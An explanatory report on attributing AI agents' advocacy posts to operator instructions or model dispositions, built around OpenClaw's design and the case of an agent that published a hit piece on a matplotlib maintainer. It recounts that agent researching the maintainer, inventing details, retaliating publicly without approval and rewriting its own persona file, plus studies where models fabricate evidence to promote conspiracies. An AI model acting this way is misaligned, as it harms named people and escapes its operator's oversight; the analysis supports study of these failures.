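# Whether an AI agent's advocacy posts come from its operator's instructions or the model's own dispositions

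## What goes into a post that an AI agent publishes?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as publishing a post without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, writes its instructions and can stop it. In 2026, agents began to publish blog posts, forum posts and emails that argue for a position or urge readers to act. Some of these advocacy posts take the side of AI agents themselves. For example, one agent wrote a post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, who had rejected its code. Readers usually want to know whether a person told the agent to write the post or whether the model's training made it inclined to do so.

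What goes into a post depends on how the agent comes to write it. OpenClaw, a free program for running a personal agent on one's own machine, is a good example because its code and documentation are public.

### From wake-up to publication

Suppose an operator has set up an OpenClaw agent to fix bugs in open-source projects, and one night, with nobody at the keyboard, it publishes a post arguing that projects should accept code from AI agents. The run began with the heartbeat, a timer that starts the agent at set intervals. As OpenClaw documented it in mid-2026, the timer fired every 30 minutes by default and sent the model a fixed text in the place where a person's message normally goes. The text told the model to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. An empty checklist cancelled the run, but if the file was missing, the run went ahead and,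 in the documentation's words, "the model decides what to do". The developers later replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, but according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation still gets a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes.

The software first assembles a system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before anything else. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists the parts. The developers supply guidance on tools, a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight, and an instruction to act on requests immediately and continue until the work is done or blocked. The software then adds text files from the agent's working folder, by default up to 12,000 characters from each and 60,000 in total. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the current files.

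| File | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules and priorities, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | The persona file: character, tone, boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | Name, "vibe" and emoji | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions, in short form | Main private session only |
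| Daily memory files | A log for each day | When the model looks them up, usually today's and yesterday's |
| SKILL.md (one per skill) | How to use a particular tool or service | When the model opens it |

SOUL.md is the most important file for advocacy. OpenClaw's guide reserves it for "voice, stance, and style", and the default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "Have opinions", so an agent is prompted to have opinions even if its operator never opens the file. The template also contains the instruction "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* was less strict in July 2026, when it called only for care with emails, tweets and "anything public".

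The model also receives the conversation so far. By default, a heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, and OpenClaw estimates the full history at around 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model's input can therefore include a remark the operator made in a chat last week, even when a heartbeat runs at night with no new message.

The agent then starts a loop, which Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe in general form in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. In each pass, it takes in input, adds it to the model's context, chooses a strategy, carries it out through tools, and observes the result. In the example, the model first requests a web page, and the software fetches it. The page is a maintainer's refusal of code written by agents. With that refusal in its context, the model could move on to another bug, write a polite reply, or message the operator.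 Instead, it produces a publishing tool call containing the finished post, and the software executes the call. OpenClaw can hold risky calls until a person approves them, but operators can switch that off, and the safety reminder in the prompt is only advice. Afterwards, the model may save a note about the episode in its memory files, where later runs will find it.

### What training contributes

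The model has habits before an operator gives it any instructions, and it acquires them in two stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a company has a neural network predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text, and adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers) so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Angry forum replies, legal briefs and manifestos require different predictions, so the network learns the patterns of each. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, call the result a repertoire of behavioural patterns associated with roles, styles, values and goals.

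Post-training makes one part of that repertoire the default. The company trains the network further, on example conversations and on judgements of which answers are better, until the model answers as a helpful assistant unless something in the prompt directs it otherwise. The rest of the repertoire remains available. Li and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt that called for impoliteness, and its answers averaged about 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, with another language model as judge. They then trained it not to reproduce those particular rude answers. It could recite fewer of them afterwards, but its new answers still averaged about 3.7, so the weights hold general ways of answering as well as particular texts.

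In an ordinary OpenClaw installation, the model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so whatever the agent seems to learn from one day to the next is stored in its files. "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen," according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents.

### Why one post has no "prompt or model" answer

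All of this can be written as p(y | x, c; w), the probability that a model with trained weights w produces output y, given situation x and instructions c. In the example, x is the page with the maintainer's refusal, along with the results of earlier tool calls. The instructions c are the system prompt, with its persona file and rules, plus anything a website has supplied about how to post there. The output y is the tool call containing the post. The distinction between x and c is not entirely sharp, since a web page can contain instructions too.

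The model produces y one token at a time, and the probability of the whole is a product:

p(y | x, c; w) = p(y₁ | x, c; w) · p(y₂ | y₁, x, c; w) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, c; w) · …

Both c and w appear in every factor, so no sentence of the post comes from the prompt alone or from the weights alone. Even when the operator dictates the text, the model copies it faithfully only because of its training. The question "Was it the prompt or the model?" therefore has no answer for a single output, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

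We can, however, answer how a specific change would have affected the agent's output. Let A be a kind of output, such as posts that argue for accepting agents' code, and let P(A | x, c; w) be the combined probability of every output of that kind. We can then ask how P(A) would have changed if the operator had deleted the persona file and left everything else alone, or had run a different model on the same files. Suppose the agent writes such a post in 40 runs out of 100, but in only 2 without the persona file and 3 with the persona file and a different model. Deleting the file removes 38 posts, and swapping the model removes 37. These differences add up to 75, more than the original 40 posts, because the posts needed both the file and the model. The differences therefore can't be shares of one total. If the other model had written the post in 39 runs, the persona file would have made a large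 difference and the choice between these two models almost none.

Whether the original instructions caused a post also depends on what replaces them in the comparison. The result can differ between an empty persona file, the OpenClaw default with its request for opinions, and a file with instructions to defer to maintainers. People who argue about whether "the prompt" caused a post often have different replacements in mind without noticing.

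These have to be statements about probability because an agent can act differently from the same starting point. Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions on an OpenClaw installation, holding fixed everything they could control, and its behavior still varied. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes scheduled a job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md. They attribute the variation to random token sampling, small differences in the context the software assembles, and changing replies from outside services. OpenClaw's session logs record only what happened in one run, so finding out what else the agent might have done requires running it again.

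A disposition is a property of w. A model has a disposition towards A if outputs of kind A stay probable across many different situations and instructions, including instructions that don't request A. A simple measure is the average of P(A | x, c; w) over a stated range of situations and instructions. The range needs stating because a wider one may include prompts under which the tendency disappears. Llama's rudeness on request is evidence that it can be rude, not that it is disposed to be. Default behaviour is narrower than a disposition because it is only what the model does when its instructions don't address the matter. One line in a persona file may change a default, but a tendency has to persist under many such lines to count as a disposition.

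### Four levels of instruction and three questions

Operators put very different amounts of direction into c. Four levels cover the range, each with a sentence that the operator in the example might have written:

- Text dictated: "Publish this word for word: 'Projects should judge the code and ignore who wrote it.'"
- Position assigned: "Write a post arguing that open-source projects should accept code from AI agents."
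- Character described: "You have strong opinions and you don't back down when people treat you unfairly."
- Nothing relevant instructed: "Check the repository every morning and fix any failing tests."

Most of the hard cases fall under "character described". An operator who wrote a character description can truthfully say that nobody told the agent to argue with a maintainer, even though the description may have made the argument many times more probable. "Nothing relevant instructed" is rarer than it looks. If an operator adds only the line about failing tests to a fresh OpenClaw installation, the agent still has a character description from the software's developers in the default SOUL.md.

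Gruber and Hilgert offer investigators a similar scale for an agent's actions: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. Their scale classifies what the agent did, after the fact, rather than what the operator wrote, as the four levels do. The agent's actions can differ from the operator's instructions, since a model may refuse to argue an assigned position or start a campaign when given only a chore.

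A post also settles three matters at once, and it helps to ask about each: who decided to post, who chose the position, and who chose the words? In the notation, the probability of a particular post splits into three factors, all of them dependent on x, c and w:

p(posting at all) · p(this position, given that there is a post) · p(these words, given the position)

A change in the instructions can change one factor without changing the others. An operator who writes "publish something on the blog every day" has decided that there will be a post, but not what position it will take. An operator who assigns a position usually leaves nearly all the wording to the model, so a reader who recognises a model's style in a post learns very little about who wanted the argument made. Conversely, a model may raise a complaint that its operator never thought of, in a tone set by the persona file.

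### Sources besides the operator and the model

A platform can also give an agent instructions. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, publishes a SKILL.md that explains how to post there. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the part that has an agent fetch a page from moltbook.com every four hours or more "and follow it", and he worried that the site's owner might turn dishonest or that somebody might break into the site. Whoever controls that page can change the agent's instructions without the operator's involvement. A third-party copy of the skill file, on Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook*, includes the line "Post when you have something to share", and a summary of the routine in Glama's *Moltbook* includes a step for considering a post once 24 hours have passed since the last. These lines prompt an agent to post but don't tell it what position to take, so the site's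 instructions can lead to a post whose argument comes from another source.

An agent that reads a forum before writing a post has other agents' arguments in its context, selected by the site's ranking system. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs collected 228,684 Moltbook posts and classed 12.88% as manipulative, meaning they used pressure, false authority or urgency to steer beliefs or behaviour. The firm warned that this category probably includes too many posts. Even if the true share were much lower, an agent that reads the site regularly would still have a fair amount of persuasion in its input.

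*When Agents Talk* attributes an agent's conduct mainly to its operator. It argues that human-written files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, though it allows that the platform and the underlying model may also shape behaviour. It calls this arrangement "delegated agency". The term reasonably describes how people set these agents up, but the firm did not test whether the files cause the behaviour, because it analysed posts without varying the files or the models behind them.

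The agent can also rewrite its instructions. The default SOUL.md ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and OpenClaw includes a request to tell the user about any change. Bau Lab reports that a newly deployed agent is generic, but after a week it has, among other things, a social media presence and "opinions about AI identity". Flux, one of the agents on the lab's site, began in a conversation with another agent, without the usual human setup.

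A line that the model adds to its own persona file counts on both sides of the "operator or model" question. It is first an output, y, which depends on the weights and on the instructions in force at the time, and from the next session on it is part of c. Someone who later keeps the file fixed and swaps the model will attribute all of the file's effects to the file, including the effects of lines the earlier model wrote. Distinguishing the operator's lines from the agent's requires earlier versions of the file or a record of who changed what.

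## Who was behind the agent that attacked a software maintainer?

The agent in the matplotlib case went by the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw. In February 2026 it picked up an issue written by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The issue described a small speed improvement from replacing one array function with another wherever the two give the same result. According to its own account, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent found three places where the swap was safe, measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, and submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or close.

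Shambaugh closed it, commenting that the issue was "intended for human contributors". He explained why in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog. Low-quality contributions from coding agents were straining the volunteers who review code, so matplotlib now requires any new code to involve a human who can show that they understand the change. In his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh adds that he had set this issue aside for beginners, and that writing it up took him longer than fixing it would have. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to merge from anyone.

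### The attack, the sequel and the apology

The agent answered with a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published roughly 30 to 40 minutes after the closure, according to Longterm Wiki. It also linked to the post under the closed request and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Willison (2026) quotes the comment in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

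The post starts with a true claim, that Shambaugh had closed the request because of who submitted it and had not reviewed the code. The agent also found that matplotlib had merged a 25% speedup of his own, and accused him of hypocrisy. That accusation holds only if one already rejects the rule, since the rule allows human contributors like Shambaugh. The agent then claimed, without evidence, that he felt threatened and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom", and called this "insecurity, plain and simple". By the end, it presented the closed request as a question of whether projects will let people like him exclude contributors "based on prejudice". Shambaugh adds that the agent searched the web for personal information about him, used it to argue that he was "better than this", and presented invented details as fact.

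*Two Hours of War* followed the same day. It reads like a work log, with entries for obstacles and next steps, but one heading is "Counterattack" and one of the lessons is "Research is weaponizable". The next steps include documenting future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights". By this point the agent was advocating for a general cause as well as complaining about one maintainer.

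An apology post followed within the same three days. The attack post stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

### What the operator said

Six days after the attack post, the person running the agent published an anonymous statement. Shambaugh's fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*, quotes it at length. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. Its main job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests.

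The operator gave the agent most of its instructions in advance. The operator had it set up scheduled jobs to check for mentions on GitHub, find repositories, submit code and respond to issues. The operator also told it to create a website and "blog frequently" about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The operator's other messages were brief, such as "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

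The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent reported the bad reception, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally. The operator's statement includes an apology to Shambaugh, worded "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". It does not explain why the agent kept running for six more days, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also notes.

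The operator had also switched the agent between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Nobody has publicly identified the model that wrote the attack post, though one commenter on Shambaugh's blog guessed that it was an open Chinese model. In the notation of the previous section, w is unknown. This rules out the most direct check, which is to run the same model again from the same situation.

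### The persona file

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a modified version of the OpenClaw default. Several of its lines are relevant to the post.

| Line in the file | How the post compares |
|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | A routine refusal becomes an insult to a capable programmer |
| "Have strong opinions." The agent should also stop hedging | Guesses about Shambaugh's motives appear as plain fact |
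| "Don't stand down." The agent should push back against bullying | The closest match: the agent hit back within the hour |
| "Be resourceful." The agent should work things out before asking | The agent researched Shambaugh and published without checking with anyone |
| "Call things out." | A match in spirit, though the example under this line is a warning to the user about a dumb idea |
| "Champion Free Speech." | A weak match: the quoted passages argue from merit and discrimination |
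| "Brevity is mandatory." | About 1,100 words |
| "Don't be an asshole." | The post imputes base motives to a named volunteer |

"Don't stand down" probably matters most, because it affects more than the agent's tone. Under the full entry, if the agent is right, it is right, and it should not let "humans or AI" bully or intimidate it. An agent with that line in its context can readily interpret a closed pull request as bullying by someone who is wrong, and it already has a recommended response. The entry applies only "If you're right", but the agent itself judges whether it is. In this case, it would have concluded from its benchmark figures that it was right about the code, but it had no comparable way to discover that it was wrong about the rule.

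The free speech line has received too much attention. The agent was complaining that it had lost a chance to contribute code, and it was still free to speak. Shambaugh, though, lists the line among those that explain the rant, and he quotes another writer, Theahura, who suspects that this line and the one about being a god "may have set it off".

The file also contains a prohibition that the agent broke. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and leaves everything else "fair game". The operator can therefore point to an explicit instruction against nastiness, but it is weak because it includes no examples or test. An agent that has already classed a refusal as discrimination may not class its own reply as nasty. The file also has nothing like the line in OpenClaw's newer template about checking before taking public actions that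 nobody asked for, and the operator's habit of answering "dont ask me" discouraged the agent from checking.

The match between file and post proves less than it first seems to. People who have read the post can look through the file for lines that fit it, and a file with this many short commands will usually have some. Other lines don't fit. If the agent had followed its file closely, the post would have been short and funny, or perhaps would not have existed. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that angry posts about rejected contributions are an old tradition in open source, which a model could have picked up from its training text without any persona file. Only experiments that change the file and keep the model fixed can separate the file's influence from the model's own dispositions.

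It is also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines look human because they contain errors that models rarely make, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment". Others are in the polished style of a model. A commenter on Hacker News quotes the operator as saying they could not tell which version of the model had introduced or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that the file had gradually changed there.

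So the origin of the line that best fits the attack is uncertain, and it is convenient for the operator to be unsure about it. The file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, so if the agent obeyed, the operator should have heard about the new line. However, the agent's post "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out" contains a second copy of the file, which matches the operator's copy except that the last several lines are missing. This makes it less likely that the operator invented the file for the statement, but it doesn't show who wrote which line, and the operator had access to the blog where the post appeared.

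### Did the operator direct it?

In his fourth post, Shambaugh uses his own judgement to assign odds to three explanations. He gives a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. In the first case, he thinks the operator may have written a combative persona file or the agent may have made the file combative through its own edits, and he suspects a mixture of the two.

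Shambaugh's best-known evidence is the timing of the account's activity on GitHub. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract this activity, and Shambaugh's third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, reports the results from a fuller version. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack post appeared 8 hours into that period. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

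The 59 hours of steady activity are good evidence that software was doing the work, since people have to sleep. But if the operator had typed one sentence, "write a post about this guy", in the eighth hour, the activity record before and after would look the same. Shambaugh notes that the operator could have sent messages at any time during those hours. He puts the odds of an unprompted agent against a directed one at 75 to 20, or nearly 4 to 1. The steady activity should barely change that ratio, because it is about equally probable under both explanations.

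The same is true of much else on his list. The research and two posts of around 1,000 words each were finished too quickly for a person to have done it all by hand. The agent's prose has the marks of machine writing, such as bold text, headers, lists and a dash every few lines, whereas the operator's statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. The operator's statement also uses curly apostrophes, which suggests a word processor, while the agent's posts use straight ones. *Two Hours of War* lists mistakes typical of an agent working through a command line, such as a program it could not find and a link in the wrong format that it had to delete and repost. All this makes the 5% explanation hard to believe, but it has almost no bearing on whether somebody gave an order.

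The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which Shambaugh thinks a troll would not have done. A commenter on his blog who signs as Évelyne suggests that the operator may have been role-playing through the agent. In her account, the operator enjoyed being a scientific programmer and took the rejection personally, all the more because the character was rejected for what it was. A single outburst followed by regret fits that account quite well. She also finds the attack out of keeping with the rest of the agent's blog. Her account is speculation, but it describes a motive that Shambaugh's argument about trolls does not address.

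The attack post stayed up after the apology, and Shambaugh also infers from this that no operator was present. This is one of his weaker points, because the operator says that the agent reported the negative feedback and that they replied. At some stage, then, a person knew about the post and left it up.

In a GitHub comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to work things out with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing, and that this guidance came only after the matplotlib incident. If true, this supports the operator's account of the order of events. However, the agent also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself the guidance, and Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on the comment. The comment also doesn't quite match the account of the operator, who recalled a single remark about professionalism and added, "That was it."

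The operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down any involvement, waited six days to make a statement. Shambaugh counts the statement as evidence that the agent acted unprompted, because the operator could have stayed silent, but counts the delay as evidence that the operator directed the agent. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which showed that its author controlled the blog. But one commenter in a second Hacker News thread argued that if a person could post there in the third week of February, a person could have posted there all along. Others in the thread thought that the statement's cocky tone resembled the agent's, and that its author had probably steered the agent more than they admitted.

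Commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a note by the security writer Bruce Schneier that passed on Shambaugh's story, Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that the public record can't settle the matter. Someone with OpenClaw's session logs could check whether a message about Shambaugh arrived before the post, but Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's actions on GitHub. Sceptics have no such message to show either, so the missing prompt doesn't support their view. Another of Schneier's readers replied that people with experience of OpenClaw consider the episode technically possible. Willison came to a similar view early on. He thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but that it would also be trivial to make one do it.

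The agent's existing routine makes it slightly more likely that the post was unprompted. Its blog and earlier posts were public before the incident, and they fit the operator's claim to have told the agent to write about its dealings on GitHub. An agent with that standing instruction and a combative persona file needs no further order to write about a fresh rejection. Shambaugh's 75% estimate is therefore reasonable, but it rests mostly on the explanation needing few assumptions, and a single log entry showing that the operator ordered the post could overturn it.

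### Who decided to post, who took the position, who wrote the words

If the operator's account is true, the case belongs under "character described". The operator did not dictate text or assign a position, but the persona file includes an instruction not to stand down, which rules out "nothing relevant instructed". If the agent wrote that line itself, the same label applies, but an earlier run of some model is part-author of the description. If the sceptics are right, the case belongs at or near "position assigned", since even a short order to hit back at Shambaugh would settle which side the post took.

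The decision to post was partly the operator's, whichever version of events is true. The operator set up the blog, asked for frequent posts about the agent's dealings on GitHub and told the agent to respond without asking first. According to the operator, the agent then chose to write about this rejection and to put the link under the closed request, where Shambaugh would see it. Without the blogging instruction, the agent might have only left an angry comment.

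Of the three questions, the evidence is thinnest on where the agent's position came from. The persona file encourages the agent to be combative but doesn't mention discrimination against AI agents or a right to contribute. The grievance came from the situation. Shambaugh said he closed the request because the contributor was not human, and the agent argued against that reason. The step from there to "AI contributor rights" could have come from the model's training, from what the agent had read on Moltbook, or from a message that hasn't been made public.

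A model almost certainly produced the post's wording. The style, speed and invented details all suggest this, and even most sceptics assume that a person prompted an agent rather than typed the post. The model hasn't been identified, so the case can't show that any particular model is disposed to write such things. It does show that at least one model in use in early 2026 could produce the post in this setting, with or without an order.

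### Whether the answer matters

Shambaugh thinks people care too much about whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator did, one person with a hundred agents can research and defame thousands of people. If the agent acted unprompted, anyone who wants the same result on purpose will find it easy to get. Either way, he argues, personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace, and it works. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's blog without reading his account or the full GitHub thread.

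He has not been entirely consistent about this. In a Hacker News comment that is evidently his, he wrote that minimally prompted behaviour would be worse than deliberate steering, because it would mean that random drift is enough to cause an attack.

A commenter on Shambaugh's second post, who signs as "ag", objects more directly that it is very important who did it, because uncertainty about the agent's role lets people pass off their own bad behaviour as a software error. ag also doubts Shambaugh's point that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post through their websites. According to ag, a person who wanted one would ask for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a hit piece, and a model might well write that.

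Shambaugh's argument holds for the person under attack, because the post does the same damage whoever wanted it. It also holds for the rules he calls for, which would identify agents and make their operators liable, whether the operator ordered the post or failed to supervise the agent. But anyone trying to prevent the next case by changing the software needs to know where the post came from. An approval step before publication would have stopped an unprompted agent, but an operator who wanted the post would have approved it. Rewriting the persona file would help only if the file led to the post, and retraining would help only if the model did. In this case, no outsider can say which model the agent used.

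## Can one model argue either side of the same question?

Even if somebody identified the model behind the matplotlib post, the post would reveal little about that model's leanings if different instructions would have made it defend the maintainers just as forcefully. The agent did go from attack to apology within three days. Researchers have tested more directly whether a model can argue either side, by giving one model opposite positions and measuring how well it argues each.

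### For and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 American adults each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a language model and rated their belief again. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, choosing the side at random. In three of the four studies, they also allowed it to lie. Participants who had heard the case for a theory later had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims.

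The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards trained away. When it argued for a theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on average, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in the second study, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to persuade people of its assigned side in 97% of conversations when assigned to argue for a theory and 99% when assigned to argue against one.

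Participants didn't notice much bias whichever side the model argued. On a scale from −2 (unbiased) to 2 (biased), those in the first study rated it 0.14 on average when it argued for the conspiracy theory and 0.19 when it argued against it. They also thought its arguments were somewhat better when it argued for the theory.

The third study added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguments against the theories remained as effective, at 11.0 points, but the effect of arguments for them dropped to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was assigned to argue for a theory, it did not do so, and often it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it retained 64% of the standard model's effect, largely by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

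In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues used newer models from four companies and explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for a theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
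| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was assigned to promote it, so assigning a model a position doesn't guarantee that it will argue for that position. The other three models were also allowed to invent evidence and mostly did, so the difference must come from GPT-5.2 itself or from OpenAI's safeguards around it.

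### Positions that somebody else chose

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and skilled people argued for the same ten positions on UK policy. They argued in text conversations with members of the public, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The study did not have a model argue both sides of a question.

The human side included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the positions by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively, and each spent about eight paid hours on research. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about a non-political subject. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although they had no part in choosing the positions.

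Most of this advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The models averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models only tied with debaters who had practised against them. The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so emphatic language didn't explain the advantage. They also used fewer hedges. A reader who senses conviction in an agent's post may partly be reacting to how many facts it contains.

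A blog post can't respond to its reader's objections, so its effect is probably smaller than these figures. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. For the question of operator or model, though, this drop matters less than the models' ability to argue very well for positions that other people picked.

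### How far a persona moves a model's stance

Operators often give an agent a character without specifying its positions. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a political character changes a model's stance. Sycophancy here means shifting towards the views a user states or seems likely to hold.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news events about US policy, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view. A model read an event and gave its opinion in up to 200 words. Three other language models then scored the answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). With five of the models, the researchers varied three things:

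- the model's persona, which was left-wing, centrist or right-wing
- whether the prompt described the political group that the user belonged to
- whether the user stated an opinion on the event

They then calculated how much of the variation in a model's scores went with each factor. The measure is η² (eta squared):

η² = (sum of squares for the factor) / (total sum of squares)

The total is the sum of every score's squared distance from the overall average. The factor's part is the same sum with each score replaced by its group's average, such as the average of all answers given under the right-wing persona. If the persona fully determined the score, η² would be 100%.

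The persona explained 24.9% of the variance for DeepSeek-V3.1 and about 21% for both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the user's identity explained more (14.5%) than the persona did (11.2%). The two were nearly tied for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. These factors left between 58% and 66% of the variance unexplained, mostly because the events differed.

Each percentage comes from the answers of a single model, so the 75% of the variance that the persona doesn't explain can't be attributed to the choice of model, which never varied. A persona can also have a large effect while explaining only 24.9% of the variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model averages −4 under the left-wing persona, 0 under the centrist one and +4 under the right-wing one. The variance of those three averages is 10.7. If that is 25% of the total, individual scores have a standard deviation of about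 6.5, yet changing the persona still moves the average by up to 8 points on a 20-point scale. Three moderate personas would have produced a smaller percentage from the same model.

The o4-mini result matters for agents because the researchers put the description of the user in the system prompt, where OpenClaw also places USER.md, the file on the user's preferences and projects. All 13 models in the wider experiment moved towards the politics they associated with the user's group, even without a persona or a stated opinion. An agent could therefore infer its operator's views from a profile and argue for something the operator never mentioned.

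Operators who state a view can't count on the model to agree with it. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B moved strongly towards the user's stated opinion, Qwen3-32B barely moved, and Kimi-K2.5 moved away from it. The tests covered single answers rather than agents. The model judges' scores also agreed only moderately with human ratings on a sample of 100 answers (a correlation of 0.63), so the large differences between models are more trustworthy than any exact score.

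### One rule, two posts

In the same study's materials, GPT-4.1 wrote two first-person opinions on every event, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, using only the evidence in the event. One event reports that after stricter air-quality standards, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance spending rose by 12%, which gives each side a figure to use.

The same can be done with matplotlib's rule that a human must understand any new code. The pair below is an illustration, not experimental output. The imagined model has the facts in the table's left-hand column and receives one of two instructions: "Write a post arguing that the project should keep this rule" or "Write a post arguing that the project should drop this rule."

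| Fact | Use in a post for keeping the rule | Use in a post for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers review the code | Their time is scarce, and the rule protects it | Short of time, they should welcome competent help |
| Coding agents have sent in many poor contributions | Checking who is responsible is quicker than reading everything | Poor code is the problem, so the rule should be about quality |
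| An agent measured a 36% speedup | A benchmark doesn't show that anyone understands the change | Users lose a faster function because of who wrote it |
| The maintainer had set the task aside for beginners | The task was there to teach somebody | The project could reserve such tasks and open the rest |
| The project had merged a 25% speedup by the maintainer | He can explain his code and repair it later | The project values speedups when a human submits them |

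The post for keeping the rule might begin:

> Volunteers review every change to this library, and coding agents have been sending them more poor code than they can handle. The rule requires one person who understands the change, which anyone who wants a volunteer's time should be able to provide.

And the post for dropping it:

> Volunteers review every change to this library, so they should welcome good code from anyone. An agent found a 36% speedup, and the project rejected the change without reviewing it. The library's users need correct, fast functions, whoever wrote them.

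Both openings start from the same fact and are worded with equal confidence, but the first leaves out the speedup and the second leaves out the flood of poor code. The first is based on a project's duty to look after the volunteers who maintain it, and the second on its duty to give users the best available code. The facts in the table don't settle which duty should come first, so a model can argue either way without stating anything false.

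Fu and colleagues found similar omissions when a user stated an opinion but didn't tell the model to argue a side. The judges marked 28% of answers as leaving out one side's facts or arguments, up from 9% when the model saw only a neutral description of the event. The share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%.

### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the published Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In an account of testing models against the Spec, OpenAI quotes its statement that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" as an example of wording that a model has to interpret. The word "generally" leaves room for refusals but doesn't specify which.

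The blogger thezvi lists the Spec's headings and their levels of authority in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Presenting perspectives from across the spectrum and taking an objective point of view are both user-level rules. These are defaults that a user can change, so a request for a one-sided post can override them. The list also includes a ban on helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views".

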